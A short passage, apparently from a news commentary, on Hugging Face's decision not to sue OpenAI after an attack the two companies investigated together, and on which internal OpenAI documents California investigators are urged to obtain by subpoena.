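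Hugging Face decided not to sue. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had said in July that he was grateful for OpenAI's collaboration, and the two companies investigated the attack together. The decision is understandable, but a company that sues can usually demand its opponent's internal documents. Public investigators will now have to obtain them instead, and California has already served OpenAI with a subpoena. The documents most worth demanding are the responders' notes from 27 June, the approval for the restart on 7 July and the executives' replies to the two employees.
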